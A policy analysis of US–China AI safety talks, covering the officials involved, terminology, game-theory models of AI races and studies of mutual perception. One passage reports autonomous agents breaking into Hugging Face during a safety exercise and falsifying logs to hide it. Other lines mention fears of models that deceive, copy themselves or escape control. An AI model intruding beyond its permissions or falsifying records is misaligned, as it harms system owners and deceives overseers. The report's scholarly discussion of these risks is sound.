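# Perceptions and Self-Fulfilling Threat Assumptions in US–China AI Safety Talks

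## The talks, the two delegations and the terms used

Since November 2023, the governments of the United States and China have held occasional talks on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Officials held one formal meeting under President Joe Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and at least one under President Donald Trump, in New York in September 2026. The rest consists mostly of a few understandings that the leaders reached at summits. Meanwhile, the two countries have competed hard for the lead in AI, and Washington has limited the sale of advanced chips to China. As a result, officials and experts on both sides come to the talks with a view of the other side's real aims.

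A government's view of its rival may be correct from the start, or it may be wrong or undecided at first and become correct because somebody acted on it. For example, a government that believes its rival is racing speeds up, and the rival sees this and starts to race. A belief that comes true this way is a self-fulfilling threat assumption. It resembles what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. Telling such a belief from a well-founded suspicion requires knowing who attended the talks, what they could promise, and what they meant by "AI safety".

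### Two accounts of the Woodside summit

The official talks go back to 15 November 2023, when Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Woodside, south of San Francisco. The White House wrote in its readout (a government's own published account of a meeting) that the leaders saw a need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through government talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the same agreement in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a two-sentence notice that does not use the words "risk" or "safety".

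The Chinese notice names the subject of the talks but, unlike the American text, doesn't state their purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, also found the fuller Chinese statement vaguer than the American one, and said the form and substance of the talks remained unclear. These differences may not mean much, since each government writes its readout with its own public in mind. Still, a Chinese official who later wanted to raise chip controls in "talks on AI" could point out that Beijing's notice did not exclude them.

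### What "AI safety" covers

In these talks, "AI safety" covers at least four dangers: loss of control, misuse, accidents and military use. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its makers did not intend and people cannot stop it. Misuse means that criminals or terrorists use a capable model for their own ends, for instance to break into a power company's network. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a similar agenda of models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state groups with open-source tools, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an essay by a participant in unofficial US–China exchanges. Chinese leaders use some of the same vocabulary. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reported from China's readout of the September 2026 summit that Xi had proposed jointly preventing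 the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, in an interview with VOA, the American government's broadcaster, divides AI incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during research and deliberate attacks, but the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, its engineers would have seen an intrusion from American machines and falsified logs, with no obvious way to tell whether anyone had ordered it. This uncertainty is the argument for an incident channel, an agreed line through which one government tells the other of a serious AI accident or attack. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and ChinaTechNews.com's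 *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) both reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to set one up.

According to Geopolitechs, American experts talked mainly about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), catastrophic risk, and whether future systems might learn to deceive people or escape human control. Chinese policymakers and industry people talked about existing issues: American chip restrictions, the registration of models with regulators, illegal content, and copyright in training data. Some of them asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead a conversation on safety.

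This is one participant's impression, and Chinese official documents complicate it. In September 2025 a national standards committee and China's cyber emergency centre issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 study of the agencies on both sides, the framework grades risks and explicitly covers loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The American worries therefore have a place in Chinese policy, though a Chinese official may not bring them up first.

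Translation causes some of the trouble. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, which in English mostly means protection from accidents, and security, which mostly means protection from people who mean harm. It appears in the name of the committee behind the framework, where the English version has "cybersecurity", and in the framework's title, where the English version has "safety". After the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted Xinhua's English account, in which Xi called on both countries to "prevent security risks associated with AI". An American could easily take that to mean spies and hackers, but if the Chinese original has *anquan*, as it very probably does, the phrase also covers runaway systems.

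The ambiguity matters most for chips. In Chinese usage, dependence on foreign chips that Washington can cut off is an *anquan* problem, so a Chinese delegate who complains about export controls at a meeting on AI *anquan* may not feel that he has changed the subject. An American who came to discuss loss of control will think he has. But language is only part of the explanation. Chinese specialists who work in English know the difference between safety and security, and a delegation may find the double meaning convenient.

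American terms have also changed. At Geneva, Newsday reported, the Biden administration asked for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". The Trump administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since 2026 it has called the technology "super intelligence", or SI. After Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimal guardrails would be good. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

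### Three kinds of channel

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track one talks are between officials, who alone can commit a government, though less firmly than one might expect. An American delegation can speak for the executive branch as long as the president wants it to, but a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. The AI talks have produced political understandings but no treaty. Asia Society counted only one concrete understanding up to mid-2026, the Lima statement of November 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and noted that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of president. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is even looser. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put it into a written statement after the talks.

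Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts. The officials usually attend in a private capacity, so they can suggest an idea without presenting it as their government's position, then report home on how the other side reacted. They can't make agreements on their government's behalf.

Track two is for outside experts only, who commit nobody but themselves and so can make concrete proposals. Geopolitechs gives a first-hand account of Americans at such meetings proposing cooperation on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), biosecurity tests, and even a hard-wired off switch in both countries' most advanced systems. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in Beijing have signed statements with Western scientists on "red lines" for AI, which neither government has to act on. The advantage of track two is that it continues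 when officials have stopped talking, as it did for most of the time between Geneva and the spring of 2026.

The line between scholar and official is less clear on the Chinese side. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who often takes part in these exchanges, also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. An American who hears him at a track-two meeting has to guess whether a remark is his own opinion or an early sign of policy, and may mistake either for the other.

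### Who speaks for the United States

The White House sets the American position. Under Biden, its National Security Council and the State Department led the Geneva delegation, and the White House statement on that meeting also lists Commerce officials. Trump does much of the speaking himself. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he resisted curbs on AI at the September summit while Xi urged safeguards.

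The Treasury now leads the US side. This is an unusual role for it, which it has because Bessent runs the trade negotiations that the AI dialogue grew out of. Asia Society expects his small staff to have trouble coordinating all the agencies that want to take part. His stated aims are fairly technical, though. In a speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he hoped to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release.

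The State Department has a bureau for arms control and strategic stability, which would naturally be responsible for any agreement on military AI. The Commerce Department has two conflicting roles, since it runs the export controls on chips and also houses CAISI, the government's largest group of people who know how to test frontier models. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Commerce further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent had voiced disagreement with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over those restrictions but later played down the disagreement.

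None of these bodies controls the release of a model. CAISI is not a regulator, and the companies voluntarily let it test their systems. Asia Society calls the general problem the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who can make decisions about the models are not the people who understand them. It finds the same gap in Beijing.

### Who speaks for China

China's Foreign Ministry states the country's principles publicly, and its department for North America led the delegation to Geneva. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue with Washington and in the same answer described the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI in China.

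The Commerce Ministry has more leverage because it administers China's export controls and helps run the trade consultations, which have included the AI dialogue since 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the first session by 21 September. Three days later, the ministry's spokesman named the two leads, Bessent and the vice-premier He Lifeng, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that preparations for a second round were part of the same trade framework.

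He Lifeng oversees finance and the trade negotiations with Washington, but not AI. Another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for science and technology policy. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, oversees the Cyberspace Administration, which approves generative AI services for release. The army has its own channel. He Lifeng is therefore powerful, but he has direct control over relatively little of what an agreement with the Americans would cover.

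Experts and research institutes advise the ministries but have no authority to negotiate. The Foreign Ministry relies on Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, whose founding dean is Xue Lan and whose honorary dean is Fu Ying, a former vice-minister. Other advisers include Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published its own framework for managing frontier risks. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai welcomed the May 2026 summit as a step towards a more pragmatic dialogue on AI. In February 2025 several leading institutes formed a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is a rough counterpart to CAISI. Some of its members test models, but the network itself does not.

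### Intentions and constraints

Each side may explain the other's actions by what it thinks the other wants (a perception of intentions) or by what it thinks the other's politics, bureaucracy and companies allow it to do (a perception of constraints).

One perception of American intentions, which Geopolitechs reports among Chinese observers, is that Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure when the lead is large. On that view, an American proposal for safety talks is a way to hold China back. Asia Times (2026) found a similar reading in Chinese media before the September summit, with commentators attributing the American request for talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand.

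As an example of how constraints can discourage cooperation even when nobody is hostile, the same author describes Chinese analysts who accept that an American president may sincerely want cooperation but still hesitate. They worry that Congress could undermine the deal, or that a later administration could use China's concessions as evidence that China had not complied.

The two doubts call for different remedies. A doubt about intentions calls for a costly signal, a step that a hostile state would be unwilling to take. Such a signal does not help if the worry is that the friendly official may be out of office in two years. The two doubts are also easy to confuse. Some Americans complained after Geneva that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not engage with frontier risks. That could show either that Beijing did not take the subject seriously or that the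 Foreign Ministry was in charge and had no technical staff to send.

### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree at Woodside to start government talks on AI | White House |
| 14 May 2024 | The two delegations meet in Geneva | White House |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima and affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Asia Society |
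| February 2025 | Chinese institutes unveil the China AI Safety and Development Association | Asia Society |
| 24 April 2026 | A US Treasury official announces that AI will be on the agenda of the next summit | Geopolitechs |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump visits China | Fudan University |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump issues an executive order on classified testing of frontier models | Asia Society |
| By 21 September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng hold the first AI session of the Trump administration, in New York | China Daily, CCTV News |
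| 24 September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet at the White House | The Business Times |
| By 26 September 2026 | Both governments announce an incident channel | Xinhua, ChinaTechNews.com |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent sets out his aims for the dialogue in a New York speech | The Straits Times |
| 16 November 2026 | The US Commerce Department tightens Chinese access to advanced chips | The Straits Times |
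| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Rediff |
| 27 November 2026 | Planned date of the next AI session | UDN |
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami | The Straits Times |

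## How a threat assumption can make itself true

The idea that a belief can produce its own evidence comes from sociology. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank that fails within two days because of a rumour. Depositors hear that the bank is insolvent and queue to withdraw their savings. No bank has enough cash on hand to repay everyone at once, so the withdrawals ruin it, and the depositors conclude that the rumour was correct. Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false definition of a situation that leads to new behaviour, which makes the definition true. He called the result a "reign of error", because whoever spread the rumour can afterwards cite the bankruptcy as proof.

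In one of Merton's shorter examples, two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, their stocks of weapons and raw materials grow, and eventually the expectation of war helps to cause one. The quotation marks are Merton's. Both sides are doing much the same thing, but each calls its own moves defensive.

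*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) breaks the process into steps that a researcher can check. In a conflict, X believes that Y is aggressive, X attacks Y, and Y hits back because of the attack. This counts as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if Y would have been peaceful had X trusted it. Biggs doesn't require the belief to be false at the start, because sometimes no fact yet makes it true or false. When police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights, nobody can say whether the crowd was peaceful before the charge. Similarly, a government may have no settled plan to race for AI until a rival's conduct forces it to choose.

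Biggs adds that at least one party must misread what happened, a condition Merton left implicit. The police think they charged because the crowd was violent. British drivers, by contrast, keep left because they expect others to, and they all know this is the reason.

Biggs is also cautious about how often such prophecies occur. In experiments, pupils picked at random did modestly better on tests after their teachers were told they were especially promising. But outside experiments, teachers' expectations are usually accurate. Even the bank run is a weaker example than it looks. Economic historians who studied American banks in the 1930s, including the Chicago panic in which Merton set his story, found that the banks that failed had already differed from the survivors beforehand. Biggs found little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. He thinks people overlook self-fulfilling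 prophecies because most beliefs that come true were right from the start, so anyone who blames a rival's hostility on earlier fears needs evidence that those fears caused it.

### The security dilemma and the spiral

Unlike Merton's depositors, states can bring about what they fear without making a mistake. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. States have no higher authority to protect them and can't be sure what a neighbour's weapons are for, so they arm as a precaution.

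In the 1970s, the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and the attacker has the advantage. Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argue that AI's civilian and military applications are often functionally identical. For instance, a team that tests whether a model can break into a power grid learns something about defending the grid, but also whether the model would be useful for attacking one. The nearest equivalent of the attacker's advantage is the benefit of developing advanced AI first, and people disagree widely about how large that benefit is.

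In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two models of conflict. In the spiral model, the opponent is afraid, so threats make the conflict worse and reassurance helps. In the deterrence model, the opponent is aggressive, so concessions look like weakness and only firmness works. The usual examples are the outbreak of war in 1914 for the spiral model and the appeasement of Hitler for the deterrence model. The right policy for one situation does harm in the other, and a rival might build up its military in either. Jervis also described a mistake that leads governments to favour the deterrence model. Leaders know that their own intentions are peaceful and assume that the rival knows this too, so when the rival arms itself, they don't see fear as a possible reason.

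Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, makes a Chinese version of the argument in an essay in *Beyond the AI Race*. Xiao thinks that talk of an "AI race" encourages policymakers to read even precautionary measures as offensive, and that this can reinforce itself over time. The essay doesn't trace a case in which this happened, so it leaves the hypothesis untested.

The historical record gives reason for caution about assuming a spiral. Kydd (2007), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, re-examined the early Cold War, which many people had described as two sides willing to compromise but too suspicious to do it. He concluded that most of the mistrust was justified, because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. Kydd accepts that two peaceful states can end up in a tragic spiral, even if both reason correctly from what little they know, but he thinks that in most spirals at least one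 state is not peaceful.

### An assurance game

A small model illustrates the difference between the two kinds. Two states each choose whether to race to build more capable AI or hold back. The invented payoffs below are for a security seeker, a state that would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
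| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

A state that seeks security prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, because racing alone brings accidents and a frightened rival as well as a lead. Its third choice is for both sides to race, and its last is to hold back while the other races. Game theorists call it an assurance game when both sides have these preferences.

Let q be the probability that the other state is also a security seeker, and assume for now that a security seeker holds back while a hostile state races. Holding back then yields 4 with probability q and 0 otherwise, an average of 4q. Racing yields an average of 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing when 4q ≥ 2 + q, or q ≥ 2/3.

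So a state that prefers restraint will race if it thinks there is only a 60% chance that its rival prefers restraint too. If the rival reasons the same way, both race, both get 2 instead of 4, and each now has evidence that the other is a racer.

The threshold is above one half because wrongly holding back does more harm than wrongly racing. Holding back against a hostile rival lowers the payoff from 2 to 0, while racing against a peaceful one lowers it only from 4 to 3. Biggs explains bank runs by the same logic. Withdrawing money from a sound bank is a nuisance, but a depositor who leaves it in a failing bank may lose everything.

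The result depends heavily on what a state gains by racing alone. If that payoff rises from 3 to 3.5, the threshold rises to 0.8, and at 4 it reaches 1. Above 4, racing is better whatever the state believes about its rival. If racing alone pays 5, for example, racing is better both when the other state holds back (5 against 4) and when it races (2 against 0), so the state would race even against a rival it trusted completely. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If either Washington or Beijing has payoffs like these, the other is right to fear it, and suspicion did not create the threat. Reassurance would not help, but a penalty for racing might, because it changes the payoffs.

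Optimists and pessimists about AI talks disagree mainly about whether the real payoffs are above or below that line, and beliefs about the technology are part of that disagreement. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a smaller advantage for the winner makes a stable mutual pause on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) possible. Certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing if the states also weigh catastrophe lightly enough, since the state that is behind becomes desperate and the one that is ahead becomes self-confident. Moderate uncertainty about whether it is possible makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither side can be sure that there is a race to win.

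### How a frightened state comes to look hostile

A state revises q when it sees what the other state does. Suppose q starts at 0.75, above the threshold, and the first state sees the other race. A hostile state always races, so how much this should add to the first state's worry depends on how often a security seeker would race in the same circumstances.

One observer knows that the other state is frightened, perhaps by the observer's own policies, and that a frightened security seeker races with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives a new q of (0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1), or about 0.73. That is still above 2/3, so this observer holds back.

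A different observer thinks that a security seeker would have nothing to fear, and so would race with probability 0.2. The new q is then (0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.375, and this observer races. Both observers saw the same thing and did the arithmetic correctly, but the one who raced started from the mistaken assumption that his own country frightens nobody, which is the mistake Jervis described. If the other state was a security seeker, it now faces a rival that really is racing.

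The patient observer's position is less secure than this calculation implies. After four such sightings, q falls to about 0.66, just under the threshold. This figure assumes the sightings are independent, but four announcements from one frightened government are closer to a single piece of evidence. More seriously, even if the frightened state has good intentions, holding back makes sense only if that state would stop racing once it saw the other side stop.

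*Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022) offers evidence on which kind of observer is more common, from a survey experiment with a representative sample of the American public. Respondents took other states' aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of cooperative ones. Officials may be better informed than the public, but they answer to it.

The effect of a misreading also depends on who knows about it. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, MIT economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) distinguish public misperceptions, which eventually lead to cooperation, from private ones, which lead to conflict traps. A government that doesn't know its rival has misread it will probably see the rival's reaction as unprovoked aggression.

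### Ways out

Suppose the observer who ended at 0.375 now sees the other side accept an invitation to talks. If a security seeker accepts with probability 0.9 and a hostile state, which also wants to look good, accepts with probability 0.8, q rises only to 0.40. If the other side instead takes a step that a security seeker would still take with probability 0.9, but a hostile state only with probability 0.2 because it would have to give up something it needs, q rises to 0.73. A costly signal is useful because a hostile state is much less likely than a security seeker to send it.

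Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other with such signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. A signal has to be large enough to deter a hostile state from sending it, but small enough for a peaceful one to risk sending it. Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who in 1988 announced a unilateral cut of half a million troops, which a state planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep.

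Offensive realists in international relations theory reply that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful states will compete. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. This doesn't show that cooperation becomes as common as the model implies, and people in a laboratory aren't staking their country's survival. Still, it counts against the view that reassurance can't work at all.

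In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for how to begin when neither side dares to take a large step. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other responds, and invites the other to do something similar of its own choosing. If the other side does, the first side's next concession is larger. If the other side takes advantage instead, the first has lost little and can respond in proportion. A single small concession could be a trick, but a side that kept up the trick through a long series of growing concessions would have to give up much more.

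Verification reduces the need for trust. If inspectors could detect cheating early enough to raise the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, the threshold in the assurance game would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. This may not be feasible for AI, because inspectors would have to look deep into both countries' military and economic secrets, as Vaynman and Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military AI recognisable, such as distinct hardware, and leave other AI alone.

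Xiao recommends modest measures, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises on system failures, a dialogue on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. By Kydd's standard these are weak signals, since a hostile state could agree to all of them without giving up much. They may be more useful against the updating error. A specialist who knows the other side's specialists well, as some American and Soviet experts on nuclear safety did, has a better idea of what frightens them and is less likely to estimate a probability at 0.2 when it should be 0.9. Merton would have expected this to work slowly. Writing about racial prejudice, he thought that false beliefs don't vanish when people hear the truth, partly because their teachers often share those beliefs.

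### Does more information calm a race?

People who propose talks often assume that rivals who know more about each other will race less. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed itself is the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners. In two formal models, information about rivals' capabilities, as distinct from their intentions, does not always help.

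*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

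Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than seeing a rival win. With n teams, the team would have won anyway in one case in n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if µ/(en) is above 1. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful. If every team knows everything, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so a narrow lead means very little safety.

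For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. When capability matters a lot (a high µ), private knowledge, where each team knows only its own strength, is safer than public knowledge, where it also knows the other's. With private knowledge, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. With public knowledge, the teams only need to be close in strength, which is more common at high µ than both being weak. When enmity and µ are both low, public knowledge is safer.

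In the model, the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning then depends on its lead and on a number m, called decisiveness. A state ahead by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time at m = 1, about 65% at m = 6 and about 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the states' choices in the public case become those of the earlier model.

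Once luck also affects who wins, public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead almost settles it. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at m = 6. Total ignorance is still never more dangerous than private knowledge. In less decisive races, states that discover they are close have less reason to cut corners, and states that discover they are far apart compete less, but discovering that they are close makes states reckless when the race is highly decisive.

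In a related model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Drawing on that line of work, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a wider gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. They cite North Korea as a weak state that sought nuclear weapons anyway.

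In their own model, both sides take less care if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. With high enmity (0.9) and both sides' precautions counting equally, the safety level in the no-information case can fall by nearly half. This result seems relevant to AI, since both countries are already testing and releasing systems.

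The historical support for this is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one example for each of the four combinations of information and gap. Sputnik, the first satellite, showed publicly in 1957 that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried its own delayed programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race, though it is hard to say which of its neighbours could have raced. The missile gap, a false American belief in a large Soviet lead, illustrates the danger of secrecy. These cases fit the model, but four illustrations can't confirm it.

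The value of exchanging information on capabilities in the AI talks therefore depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring it from what governments say, since a government that expects rapid progress probably thinks small leads matter a great deal. In the model, such a government cuts safety whether or not it is right about the technology. According to EA Forum's *AI race*, public leaders' talk of a winner-take-all contest may be hazardous in itself because it is likely to hinder cooperation. Nobody can safely recommend keeping the two sides ignorant of each other's capabilities, either. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and in their model lower enmity reduces the risk in every case.

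### Four questions for each case

The definitions and the models lead to four questions about any claim that a threat assumption made itself true:

1. Was the belief false or undecided when people acted on it?
2. Did the belief cause the action?
3. Did the action change what the other side did?
4. Do real conflicts of interest, or interests at home, explain the outcome better?

The first question is about the other side's plans at the time. Its later conduct can't settle this, because by then a security seeker and a hostile state may both be racing. Documents from before the action are the best evidence, but few are public for recent Chinese and American decisions, so the answer will often be "undecided" or "unknown".

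On the second, Biggs criticises Merton's main example, in which white Americans denied black Americans a decent education because they believed them to be inferior. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of an excuse for hatred and fear, and that changing it would not have given black Americans better schooling. An official or a company that wants money for AI may likewise cite a Chinese or American threat as an excuse. The belief counts as a cause only if the decision would have been different without it.

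The American atomic bomb shows why the third question is separate. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the project, and Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying later that he would have done nothing for it had he known the Germans would fail. The belief that Germany was close was false, and it led to action on a huge scale. But the work was secret, Germany did not speed up because of it, and no German bomb appeared. In a case where the rival did react, the first thing to check is the order of events, since a programme that was already under way can't have started in response. It is harder to establish what the rival would have done otherwise. A comparison can sometimes help, for example between an industry the action hit and a similar one it spared.

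The fourth question returns to the prisoner's dilemma. Two states may want the same territory or markets, or one may gain so much by racing alone that trust would make no difference. Some people at home may also benefit from the quarrel. Biggs points out that a politician can gain by deliberately provoking another state to attack, provided the public believes the attack was unprovoked. He still counts this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it works only if the public mistakes the order of events, but better information for the leaders would not stop it.

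The answers can also be a matter of degree. A country that always meant to make its own advanced chips may make them several years sooner because of an embargo. In that case, the belief behind the embargo explains little more than the timing.

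## How perceptions are studied, and what the studies find

To answer two of the four questions, a researcher has to find out what officials believed before they acted, and whether they would have acted differently if they had believed something else. Officials seldom discuss this frankly while the rivalry continues, so most of the research relies on published texts. Anyone can check these texts, but they were written with an audience in mind.

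### Comparing what the two sides say about AI

The simplest method is to collect statements by prominent people. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, looked for public statements by officials, leading academics and company experts in both countries. For China, they first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all intellectual work that people do, then added terms such as "existential risk".

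Researchers found people in both countries worrying about the same things. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", runaway growth in AI's abilities, would by default end in catastrophe. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, told companies in 2024 to be careful with any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. Four US senators warned that terrorists or foreign adversaries could misuse advanced AI to cause widespread harm.

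This collection can't show how common such worries are, because Wasil and Durgin deliberately included only statements that acknowledged serious dangers. Dismissive remarks by equally prominent people might be just as easy to collect. The method also misses how people rank these dangers, since a statement acknowledging a danger would qualify even if its source considered that danger a low priority. For example, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing research group Concordia AI, a report by a state-affiliated Chinese think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

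For a more systematic study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gathered 44 policy and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its own public. They read the documents line by line, sorted 430 quotations by subject and graded how far the two countries agreed.

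| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, bringing interested parties together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on inputs, liability, pilot schemes |

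Agreement was strongest on fairly uncontroversial subjects. The two sides sometimes use similar words for different tests of dangerous capabilities. CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, checks what models produce about hazardous chemicals, which it treats as illegal content along with gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused more on how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. Officials from both countries could therefore agree to "test for chemical risks" but measure different things.

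The American half of this comparison is now dated. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 come from executive-branch documents, and many of those are from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. The grades also rest on judgement. Two of the researchers graded each case separately and settled their disagreements by discussion, and the team did not formally measure how consistently it had sorted the quotations.

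Neither study is about what Americans and Chinese think of each other. Two governments may be equally afraid of losing control of AI while each believes that the other would use a pause to get ahead. Fearing an accident does not make a government trust the other side more unless it believes that the other side is sincerely afraid too.

### Chinese military writing about the United States

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, examines 140 articles from CNKI, China's largest academic database, published between 1988 and 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of them. The study combines a reading of every article with computerised word counts.

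The United States serves in these articles as both an example to follow and a standard of comparison. Ninety of the articles mention it, and it comes up more often than all other countries combined. The earliest article, from 1988, discussed computer systems that help commanders make decisions, noted how fast the Americans were developing them, and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Few other articles appeared until about 2015.

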